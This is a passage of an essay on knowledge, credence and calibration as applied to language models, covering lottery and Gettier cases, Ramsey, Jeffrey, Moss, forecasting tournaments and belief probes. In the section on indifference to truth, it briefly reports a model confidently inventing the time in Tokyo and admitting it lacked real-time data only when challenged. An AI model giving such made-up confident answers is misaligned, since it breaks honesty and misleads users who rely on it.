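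Infallibilism, the view that knowledge requires certainty, has a serious drawback because it could leave people knowing very little. Climenhaga grants, for the sake of argument, that people can be certain only of facts about their own minds and of truths they grasp immediately by intuition. If so, nobody who has merely read about Fight Club knows who directed it. A language model has only high credence, but so do the people who ask it questions, so the distinction between knowledge and high credence no longer separates a model from a well-informed person.

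Fallibilists have tried to explain why it sounds odd to claim to know something while admitting that it might be false. In an example from *Concessive Knowledge Attributions and Fallibilism*, a zoo visitor claims to know that an animal called Harry is a zebra, but adds that Harry might be a disguised mule. Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew hold that this is improper to say but need not be false, because mentioning the mule suggests that there is some reason to take the possibility seriously. Jason Stanley replies that such sentences do tend to be false, but that they don't express what fallibilists believe. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) takes a middle position, on which the sentence is contradictory and what people know must be certain in the relevant sense, but their grounds for knowing it need not logically guarantee it. That would answer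 one common complaint about language models, that training text never guarantees the truth of an answer.

Lewis tries to avoid the choice. He says that someone knows something when their evidence eliminates every possibility of error, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". People often restrict the word "every" in this way. Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, means only the glasses at hand. "We" are the people discussing whether someone knows, and Lewis gives eight rules for what we may ignore. We may never ignore what is actually the case, which is why knowledge is factive. Nor may we ignore a possibility that strikingly resembles one we may not ignore. We may usually ignore the chance that perception, memory or testimony has failed. But once somebody mentions a possibility, we are no longer ignoring it, which is why a sceptic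 can seem irresistible in a seminar but silly in everyday conversation. *Inductive Fallibilism* objects that the eight rules are an elaborate inductive logic, as fallible as any other.

If we extend Lewis's account to language models, people could often say truly that a model knows who directed Fight Club. The same words might become false once someone pointed out that five of the model's hundred answers were wrong. Those errors actually occurred, so we may not ignore them, and perhaps we may not ignore the possibility of a similar error in its answer about Fight Club. That depends on how closely the cases resemble each other, and the resemblance is slight if the five errors were all guessed birthdays. Lewis also defines evidence by a subject's experience and memory, so extending his account would first require settling what counts as either in a model, which is unclear.

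### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Your credence that your ticket will lose should be 0.999. Even if it does lose, most philosophers deny that you *knew* it would. One reason to agree with them is that people keep their tickets until they hear the result. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, reports that this verdict is widely accepted but has no agreed explanation.

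No credence threshold below 1 is sufficient for knowledge. Suppose someone claims that a true belief is knowledge if it is held with a credence above some threshold t, where t is somewhat below 1. In a lottery with n tickets, where n is greater than 1/(1 − t), the credence that a given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/n. This is above t, but the ticket-holder still does not know that the ticket will lose. As Lewis writes, there is "no number great enough". If the threshold is 0.9999, for example, any lottery with more than 10,000 tickets is a counterexample.

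Knowledge does not require a credence of 1. When a radio announcer reads out the winning lottery number and it isn't yours, you know that you have lost. But the announcer may have misread a digit or had a misprinted sheet, and in a large lottery such an error may be more likely than your ticket's winning was before the draw. Ochoa Echeverria uses such cases to show that we know many things on evidence that makes them less probable than that a given ticket will lose. You can learn from a neighbour that a shop is open, though neighbours are sometimes mistaken. Similarly, courts will normally hold someone liable on the word of an eyewitness who is about 70% reliable, but not on a statistic alone that makes the claim 90% likely.

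The radio announcer is also a problem for infallibilists. They can easily explain why the ticket-holder does not know, since 0.999 is less than 1. But the same explanation implies that the radio listener does not know either.

Language models can be in the same position as the ticket-holder. If a model is asked whether a woman it has no information about was born on 29 February, "no" deserves a credence of about 0.9993, because that date occurs once in 1,461 days. The model might be equally confident that Fincher directed Fight Club, but it got that answer from texts about the film, whereas the birthday answer would be the same for any stranger. A confidence score alone therefore does not distinguish the two kinds of answer.

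Philosophers disagree about what the ticket-holder lacks. One popular suggestion is that her belief could easily have been false. Lewis instead applies his rule about resemblance. Some ticket will actually win, so we may not ignore the possibility that that ticket wins. Since all the tickets are alike in this respect, we may not ignore the possibility that any other ticket wins, including hers. One can also say that the ticket-holder does know, but then she ought to be willing to give her ticket away.

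### A thousand answers together

The lottery argument concerns one proposition at a time. Thresholds have another problem, which appears when somebody combines answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a credence of 0.999 each, and the credences are calibrated and the errors independent. The probability that all the answers are true is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

At least one is probably false, and the expected number of errors is exactly one.

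Suppose that any true answer with a credence above 0.99 counts as knowledge, and that all 1,000 answers happen to be true. The model then knows each of them. Normally, someone who knows A and knows B can combine them and know "A and B". If the model keeps combining answers, it ends up knowing that all 1,000 are true, although its credence in that should be only 0.37. The combined credence falls below the threshold at the eleventh answer. Defenders of the threshold must therefore either abandon it or deny that people can always combine what they know.

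In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, those beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, but you know that one will win. Ochoa Echeverria holds that having justification for each of many beliefs does not give you justification for all of them together.

The view that knowledge differs in kind from confidence seems to handle the conjunction problem better than a threshold view does. Infallibilists require a probability of 1, and 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1. Williamson's theory also gives everything one knows a probability of 1 on one's evidence. But if the model really knew all 1,000 answers, it could combine them and come to know that it had made no mistakes, even though its method gets through 1,000 questions without error only 37% of the time. Similarly, a careful author of a reference book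 may know every entry, but it would be rash of her to announce that the book contains no errors. The conjunction problem therefore counts against threshold views, but also against any view on which fallible thinkers know a great deal and can freely combine what they know.

### Gettier's cases

Perhaps the ticket-holder lacks some further ingredient that would turn a justified true belief into knowledge. Edmund Gettier's 1963 article made the search for that ingredient famous. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown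 is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own one, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Both of Smith's conclusions are justified and true, but he doesn't know either of them.

Smith reasons from a false belief both times, so Russell's 1912 rule already excludes both cases. Other cases involve no obvious reasoning. A student sees what looks like Mark at his desk and believes that Mark is in the room. The figure is a perfect hologram, but Mark happens to be crouching under the desk. Linda Zagzebski found a general recipe for such examples, in which a belief has as much support as a definition of knowledge requires, bad luck makes it false, and a second piece of luck makes it true after all. The recipe works against any definition that allows a belief to have the required support and still be false.

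The recipe does not work against infallibilists, who hold that a belief that could be false never has enough support to be knowledge. Knowledge-first philosophers say the long series of failed repairs is to be expected if knowledge is not made of parts. The failures are some evidence for that view, but not much, because people have also failed to define "chair" exactly, and few conclude from this that chairs are not made of parts.

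### A connection to the fact

A natural reply is that Smith and the ticket-holder lack a connection between their beliefs and the facts. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that a belief is knowledge only if the fact caused it in an appropriate way. The coins in Smith's pocket played no part in his reasoning. The ticket-holder would have believed the same thing if her ticket had won, whereas the draw caused the radio listener's belief through the announcer's report. The answer "David Fincher" is also causally connected to the fact, because the making of the film led to its credits, then to articles, and then to the training text. The answer about 29 February has no such link to the woman's birth.

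On this view, knowledge and belief can be the same kind of state. A burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it. A burn from a lamp may look identical under a microscope, and nobody thinks sunburn is a fundamentally different condition of the skin. Likewise, a known answer and a lucky one could be the same kind of state with different histories. This also explains why no level of confidence is high enough to guarantee knowledge. Greater confidence does not connect the believer to the fact, just as a worse burn is no more likely to have come from the sun.

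It is hard to specify which causal connections are appropriate. Suppose a journalist sees a film's credits and later misremembers the director's name, but a typing error in the article restores the right one. A model trained on the article alone will answer correctly, and the film is at the start of the causal chain, but the answer is right only by luck. Requiring the connection to be of the kind that produces knowledge would make the definition circular. Mathematics raises a different problem, because people know that 84 is not a prime number, but that fact doesn't seem to cause anything. Later theories replace causation with reliability, or with the requirement that the belief could not easily have been false, but they have their own counterexamples.

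Cook Wilson would have objected that an outside connection makes no difference to the knower, who might be in the same position without it. This objection depends on his principle that people who know can tell that they know, and the cases of the sober man and Williamson's woman at dawn both give reason to doubt that principle. Without it, the lottery and Gettier's cases show only that knowing takes something other than more confidence, not that it is a separate kind of state. A connection to the fact is a simpler candidate for what else is needed than an indefinable mental state. Knowledge-first philosophers can still fairly point out that every description of the connection so far has had exceptions.

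The two positions have much the same practical consequence for the hundred answers. To find out which of the 95 true answers the model knows, a researcher has to find out what each answer depends on, because the model's confidence is 95% for all of them.

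## The view that degrees of confidence are enough

Many people who work with probabilities think a sensible credence is all anyone needs to act. They would not bother to find out which of the hundred answers the model knows, because they think calling an answer "knowledge" would not help anyone decide what to do with it.

### Asking the way

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, set out the basic idea in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He was interested in belief as a "basis of action". In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sets off along it, but then sees a man some way off across the fields and has to decide whether it is worth walking over to ask the way.

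Let r be the value of reaching the right place, w the value of ending up in the wrong one, and f the cost of the walk. If the man gives correct directions, asking is worth r − f. Carrying on without asking is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average, where p is the traveller's credence that the road is right. The two are equal when

p = 1 − f / (r − w).

Ramsey proposed measuring credences by what people are prepared to do. Suppose taking the wrong road would waste an hour, and a traveller would accept a detour of at most six minutes to ask the way. The traveller's credence that the road is right is then 1 − 6/60, or 0.9.

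The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey later argued that credence could take the place of knowledge. In *Probable knowledge* (1968, reprinted in 2016), he observed that knowledge is supposed to be sure, and that we can be sure of very little outside logic, mathematics and immediate experience. Most of science would then have to be "probable knowledge", which sounds like a contradiction. Russell had responded to the same difficulty by calling most of what we take for knowledge probable opinion. Jeffrey thought philosophers should give less importance to knowledge and see how far they could get with belief.

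### Printing a poster

Suppose a film club wants to put the director's name on its posters for *Fight Club*. A model answers "David Fincher", and its credence of 0.95 is well calibrated. If the name is wrong, the club will have to reprint the posters for £200. A volunteer could look it up first, which would take £4 worth of time and, let us assume, always give the right name. The club could also leave the name off, and lose £15 in ticket sales. The expected costs depend on the credence:

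| Credence in the answer | Print now | Check first | Leave the name off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | £42 | £4 | £15 |
| 0.95 | £10 | £4 | £15 |
| 0.99 | £2 | £4 | £15 |

At a credence of 0.95, the club should check the answer, because checking costs £4 and printing straight away has an expected cost of 0.05 × £200 = £10. Ramsey's formula puts the break-even point at 1 − 4/200, or 0.98. For an online notice that costs only £20 to correct, the expected cost of an error is £1, so the club should use the answer without checking. Checking before printing would be worthwhile even if the volunteer caught only nine errors in ten, since its total expected cost would be £5, half that of printing at once.

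Suppose that someone with a perfect theory of knowledge sorts a hundred such answers and finds that the model knew 80, was right by luck about 15, and was wrong about five. The 15 lucky names would serve the club's poster as well as the 80 known ones. If the club could learn in advance that an answer was knowledge, it could skip the check, but only because known answers are true, so learning that the answer was true would be just as useful. Nobody can tell the club either thing before the check, because the model is equally confident of all hundred answers and neither it nor the club has any other evidence.

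If they did have other information, it ought to change the credences. Perhaps 80 of the questions are about famous films, where the model is right 99% of the time, and 20 are about obscure ones, where it is right 79% of the time. The average is still 95%. A club that can't tell the two groups apart should check every answer, for £400. If it can tell them apart, it should print the 80 answers about famous films unchecked, at an expected cost of £160 from errors, and spend £80 on checking the others. The total is £240, so the club saves £160 by using better credences, without deciding which answers are knowledge.

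Luck may still matter for the next question. If the club discovers that the model got a name right only because of a typing error in some article, it should trust the model less in future, but that just means having a lower credence in its answers.

### The Lockean thesis

People often say that they believe something without giving a number, so a theory built on credences needs some account of outright belief. The most popular account is the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke. It holds that one should believe a proposition outright if and only if one's credence in it is high enough. Some philosophers go further and say that an outright belief *is* a high credence. Philosophers also disagree about whether the threshold is fixed or varies with the subject and the circumstances.

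With a threshold of 0.9, the model should believe all of its hundred answers, and with a threshold of 0.97 it should believe none of them. Any particular figure looks arbitrary, but one can derive a threshold from how bad it is to be wrong. Say that a true belief is worth one point, a false belief costs r points, and suspending judgement scores nothing. At credence c, believing has an expected value of c − (1 − c)r, which is positive when

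c > r / (1 + r).

The threshold is 0.9 if a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and 0.95 if it is 19 times as bad.

The thesis leads to Kyburg's lottery paradox, since it implies that one should believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose. Lockeans can accept this by treating outright belief as a rough summary of credence that is good enough for one question at a time, and using the credences themselves to reason about a thousand tickets together.

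Michael Shaffer argues that Foley's threshold view also conflicts with the safety condition on knowledge, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Beliefs about lottery tickets can pass the threshold and still fail this condition. The conflict need not be a problem for someone who, like Jeffrey, doesn't require knowledge. Even someone who does require it could say that the lottery belief is reasonable but isn't knowledge.

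### Forecasting without knowledge

People judge a weather forecaster by how her probabilities compare with the weather over many days, without asking whether she *knows* it will rain when she gives a 70% chance. They now judge AI forecasters in the same way.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, give probabilities for future events. It compares them with a team of experienced human forecasters, the Pros. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Once the outcome of a question is known, a forecaster's score depends on the probability it gave that outcome.

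In the summer round, the Pros were barely ahead. As Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. That is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. A year earlier the Pros had been about 20 points ahead:

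| Round | Bot team's score against the Pros (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was significant in three of the four rounds in 2024 and 2025, but the small change between spring and summer 2026 could easily be chance. The best individuals are still human. Pros took the top four places in the summer individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Choosing the right bots also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros.

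In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, also concludes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters are now close to the best humans. A year earlier, he had written that AI forecasters could not compete with them.

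All these comparisons need only the probabilities and the outcomes. A bot that gave 0.9 to the winner of an election gets the same score whether it studied the polls or made a lucky guess. Over hundreds of questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the organisers can identify the better forecasters without asking which of their forecasts were knowledge.

But somebody has to establish who won the election. Once Metaculus has settled a question, it treats the outcome as a fact when scoring forecasts, with no probability attached. Critics of the credence view think something similar happens whenever anyone learns from evidence.

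### Learning from a voice

The textbook rule for changing one's credences is called conditioning. If p is a person's old credence function and q the new one, then after learning some evidence E, the person's credence in any hypothesis H should be

q(H) = p(H | E),

which is the credence the person previously had in H on the supposition that E was true. The rule gives E itself a credence of 1. The critics conclude that credences depend on something that the person already knows. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing could be probable unless something was certain. Williamson's theory, which identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows, supports the same objection without requiring anyone to feel certain.

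Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, answers with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare and are sure the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, but have no idea which. When you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Something definite about the sound changed your mind, but you can't describe it in a sentence, and you wouldn't recognise the right sentence if someone else wrote it down. So there is no E to put into the rule. Jeffrey thinks we recognise friends' faces and familiar foods in much the same way.

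His alternative lets the new credence in Gielgud stay at 0.9 and works out how other credences should change. Take the hypothesis H that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. With O for Olivier and G for Gielgud, the formula is

q(H) = q(O) p(H | O) + q(G) p(H | G).

Jeffrey says only that H is likely if the reader is Olivier and unlikely if he is Gielgud. If we make these probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, hearing the voice lowers your credence in H from 0.5 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, without making anything in the calculation certain.

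The formula is correct only if hearing the voice does not change the conditional credences, which Jeffrey calls the rigidity condition. The condition presumably holds here, because you learn nothing new about whether Olivier loved Leigh from the sound of someone reading Shakespeare. If the reader had stopped to talk about Leigh, it might fail. Bogen (2017) writes in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* that Jeffrey had shown how to do what Lewis thought impossible. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes the wider position that Jeffrey built on this, in which judgements of probability are basic and a change of belief can be justified without new certainties.

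Jeffrey's formula shows that learning can start without certainty, but it doesn't explain why 0.9 was the right reaction to the voice. Someone with no ear for voices might jump to 0.9 for no good reason and still apply the formula correctly. Jeffrey writes that features of the sound "rightly" made you think it was Gielgud. A defender of knowledge can fairly ask what makes the reaction right, if not that you know what Gielgud sounds like. Jeffrey could reply that a good record of recognising voices is enough, and that one can check such a record as one would a forecaster's.

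### Suing a stranger

Equal credences may also entitle people to do different things. Sarah Moss discusses a well-known example in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), which MacFarlane (2019) retells in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the spectators climbed over the fence without paying. They pick a spectator, Elwood, at random. Their credence that he climbed the fence should be 0.6. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet it seems clear that they can't sue him.

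A defender of credence can argue that if the organisers could win on statistics alone, they could successfully sue all 1,000 spectators, including the 400 who had paid. Buying a ticket would no longer protect anyone from a lawsuit, so people would have less reason to buy one. An eyewitness might be wrong just as often, but a person who pays is less likely to be seen climbing the fence. Courts therefore have a practical reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, whether or not either produces knowledge.

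That doesn't explain why it would also be unfair for an acquaintance to blame Elwood outside court. The credence view can appeal to morality to explain this. Easwaran, in a review of Moss's *Probabilistic Knowledge*, compares two inferences. If 90% of the birds that make a certain sound are yellow, one may conclude that the bird making it now is yellow. If 90% of the people at a rodeo stole their seats, it seems wrong to conclude that a particular person did. Since the statistics are the same, the difference seems to lie in what we owe to people rather than in the strength of the evidence.

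A school might ask a model whether a student had cheated. The model might answer "yes" with a credence of 0.95 because 95% of the class cheated, or because it had read messages in which the student arranged to buy the answers. A bookmaker could offer the same odds in both cases, but the school should punish the student only in the second. So the school needs to see the evidence behind the answer as well as the confidence score.

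Even when nobody is to blame, deciding whether to rely on an answer can also take more than a single number. Jeffrey's theory partly allows for this, because it represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of just one. Someone who gives A a credence of 0.3 and B a credence of 0.8 need not have an exact credence in "A and B", which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Similarly, a model that answers on little evidence might be better described as having a credence between 0.7 and 0.99 than one of exactly 0.95, and a cautious user would rely on it less. Ranges don't help with Elwood, though, because the 60% figure is exact.

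### "Probably" and "is"

If an outright belief is just a high credence, it is puzzling that people distinguish so carefully between "the restaurant is on the left" and "the restaurant is probably on the left". If the restaurant turns out to be on the right, the person who said "is" was wrong, while the one who said "probably" can reply that it was a reasonable thing to think. Similarly, someone holding a lottery ticket will readily say that it will probably lose, but may not be willing to say that it will lose.

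Moss explains the difference as loose speech. When people say that a meeting starts at 3:00, they mean close enough to 3:00 for the purpose at hand. Similarly, as Easwaran explains, saying that someone believes or knows something means that the person's credence is close enough to certainty for present purposes. "For sure" demands a closer match, as "precisely" does with times. "Probably" changes what the speaker claims, rather than stating the same claim more loosely.

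On this account, a speaker who answers without hedging tells the listener that any remaining doubt can be ignored for now. A credence of 0.95 might be high enough to do this in a pub quiz but not in a hospital. Lottery tickets are harder to explain, since people hesitate to say that a ticket will lose even when their credence is 0.999, but will state much less certain things without hedging. Perhaps people talking about a ticket cannot ignore the small chance of winning, because that chance is the reason for having the ticket.

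### Knowing that something is likely

Moss agrees with Jeffrey that credences are central, but she does not want to give up the concept of knowledge. She argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. In an example from MacFarlane, a person might know that the probability of snow tomorrow is between 50% and 90%.

For Moss, believing that snow is likely is simply having a high credence in snow. It is not a belief about frequencies, evidence or anyone's state of mind. Her claim is therefore different from saying that someone can know how often it snows in such weather, which sounds uncontroversial. She represents what a person believes as a set of probability spaces, each made up of some possible worlds and the probabilities of what is true in them. "Snow is likely" is the set of all spaces that give snow a high probability, and a person believes it if their own credences form one of those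 spaces. "It will snow" is the set of spaces in which snow is certain.

A credence can be justified and appropriate but still fall short of knowledge, just as a true belief can. Suppose a weather app has frozen on last month's forecast of a 70% chance of rain, and today's forecast happens to be the same. Someone who trusts the app has the right credence by luck, like the person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Moss explains the rodeo case similarly. The organisers have a justified credence of 0.6 about Elwood, but they don't know that he is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the crowd statistics. Easwaran adds that in Moss's theory the context partly determines which possibilities count, and that legal and moral rules can require us to consider that an individual may differ from the group.

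Since knowledge is factive, Moss also has to say how it can be *true* that something is 50% likely. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin but not looked at it. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. Either the coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed heads, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads.
3. If it landed tails, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads.
4. So it is not 50% likely that it landed heads, and you can't know that it is.

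Moss replies that the argument would need a stronger first premise, that either it is *certain* that the coin landed heads or it is *certain* that it landed tails. Before you look, neither is certain. MacFarlane accepts the reply but thinks a problem remains. You can predict that once you look at the coin, you will know one of two things: that heads is certain, or that tails is. Both contradict the claim that heads is 50% likely, and two contradictory things can't both be known. So if you know now that heads is 50% likely, you must expect to form a false belief when you look. MacFarlane avoids this by making the truth of such claims relative to a person's information, but Moss rejects relative truth.

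The safety condition also raises a difficulty for credences, because in a very similar situation the coin landed tails, and heads is apparently not 50% likely there. Moss answers that probabilities depend on how one describes things. A lottery ticket is unlikely to have won under the description "ticket 23433", but not if a television presenter has just named it "Winner". MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to the sceptic, since a person can vividly imagine that her ticket won and still know that it probably didn't. He suggests that Moss drop the safety condition here and look for another way to exclude luck.

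### What a model would need

To know in Moss's sense that its answer is 95% likely, a model would have to have a credence of 0.95, not just print "95%", and that credence would have to be appropriate by more than luck. A model that is 95% confident of everything could be perfectly calibrated on the hundred questions but get only 60% right on a harder set. Its calibration on the first set would then be a coincidence, so it would not have known that those answers were 95% likely. A model whose confidence falls when the questions get harder has a better claim to know how likely its answers are.

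Even a dependable average might not be enough for a model to know how likely a particular answer is to be right. If the model has only its 95% accuracy rate to go on, it is in the same position as the organisers of the rodeo. To know that a certain person's birthday is 95% likely to be 4 May, it would have to rule out that birthdays are an exception to its usual record.

Factivity adds a further condition. MacFarlane points out that anyone who says a person knows something is likely must also think it likely. An examiner with the correct answers in hand is certain about each of the model's hundred answers, so the examiner can't agree that any of them is *exactly* 95% likely. But "at least 95% likely" includes certainty, so the examiner can say that the model knew Fincher was at least 95% likely to be the director. The examiner can't say this about the five false answers, however reasonable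 the model's credence in them was. Moss accepts the same result for a criminal who thinks James Bond is probably in London when he isn't, because the criminal's belief is false, though it may be justified.

If Moss is right, a confident answer can be both knowledge and a high credence. A model's 0.95 credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* can be knowledge that he very probably directed it. To know, strictly speaking, that he did, the model would have to rule out every possibility that someone else did, and at 0.95 it hasn't done so. In loose speech, people might still say that it knows who the director was.

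Moss's theory gives less support to the view that we can do without knowledge altogether, because it applies the distinction between knowing and being luckily right to credences. Two models may both be 95% confident and right 95% of the time, while only one knows how likely its answers are to be right. The film club could use either for its posters, as long as the questions stay the same. If the club moves on to silent films and both models make more mistakes, only the model that was calibrated for good reasons will become less confident.

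## Whether a model has beliefs or credences at all

Moss, like Russell and Jeffrey, assumes a subject who believes things to some degree. We have only assumed that the model with the hundred answers has a credence of 0.95. If models have no beliefs or credences, their confident answers are neither knowledge nor high credence, and none of the theories discussed so far applies to them.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

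Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if models do have them, current ways of measuring them may give the wrong figures.

Researchers' statements about a model's confidence are hard to read as shorthand for token probabilities. A token probability is the probability that a particular token comes next, whereas researchers attribute confidence in claims about films or chemistry. Keeling and Street argue that many of these researchers want more than well-calibrated scores for users to rely on, because they want to build honest models and worry that a model might produce calibrated numbers just by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes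 sense only if the model has a confidence of its own for the imitation to misrepresent.

People may mean it literally when they say that a model has credences, and still be wrong. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour, and they allow that a computer could have the same kind of state as a brain. The best argument they find for credences in models is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can find its way around a simulated space with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, but it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language.

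Probes provide some further evidence. They can use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence it is processing is true, so the activations contain information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences. Even if the probe detects a belief-like state, that state might be an outright belief rather than a credence.

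### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who hasn't done the reading and tries to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if some of his remarks are right.

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT is a bullshitter in this sense. Either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or it intends to do what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. It often produces true sentences because people write more true sentences than false ones. But on this view it is bullshitting even when it is right, so the model was doing the same thing when it gave the 95 true answers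 as when it gave the five false ones.

The first half of this argument proves little, since a thermometer has no intentions either, yet its readings depend on the temperature. The second half infers how a model works from what its designers trained it to do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject a similar inference, that models know nothing because they only predict the next word. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things as a by-product.

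*The Polite Liar* attributes the indifference to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's replies. Raters tend to prefer fluent, confident replies to "I don't know", so models learn to sound sure. In a 2024 exchange, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It answered 3:47 PM, and admitted that it had no access to real-time data only when the user objected. This is a reasonable criticism of how developers trained that model, but they could have rewarded it for admitting ignorance. Fisher (2024) similarly concludes in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models can bullshit by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that they need not do so if they have appropriate guardrails.

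Human bullshitters have plenty of beliefs. A student bluffing in class believes that he is in a classroom and that he hasn't done the reading. So even if models are bullshitters, denying that they believe anything, as the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard does, requires a view about what belief is.

### Playing the part of a belief

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it does what beliefs do, just as a heart is whatever pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. Beliefs respond to evidence, fit together with other beliefs and guide action. It is hard to decide how much of this a state must do to count as a belief.

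*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says something to the same effect, when asked directly. This definition is so undemanding that a recorded phone message giving a shop's opening hours nearly meets it.

Researchers usually find out people's credences by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Researchers can look inside a model much more easily than inside a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely. They propose four requirements for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

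One requirement is accuracy, meaning that the representation should be mostly right about things the model ought to know, since true beliefs are meant to explain why models perform so well. But accuracy on a set of test sentences is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

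The representation should also be coherent. If it marks a sentence as probably true, it should mark the negation as probably false, and it should treat paraphrases alike. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

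Uniformity means that the same representation should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against it. In some cases, truth seemed to correspond to different directions in a model's activations for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for the convenience of researchers. A model that tracked the truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to find.

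Finally, the model has to use the representation. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was probably guiding its advice.

These conditions allow for false beliefs. The model's five false answers could be beliefs just as much as its 95 true ones, if the same representation marked them all as true and the model relied on it.

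Later research suggests that models meet the coherence requirement only roughly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact probabilistic coherence in models' internal representations. It recommends measuring how far models depart from coherence rather than declaring that they have or lack beliefs.

### Predicting one answer from another

One can also test for beliefs without looking inside a model. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe a view on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into an experiment on nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6.

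They gave each model 500 cases in each of three fields: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher result. For every case they used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to account for all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. If P is the probability that the model chooses to act (by testing the patient, for example), their formula is

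log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)).

Each prompt has its own constants α and β. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more willing to act. If a model's responses were unrelated, no choice of z would predict them.

For the most capable models, a hidden number z, estimated for each case from some of the responses, predicted the other responses well. It ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

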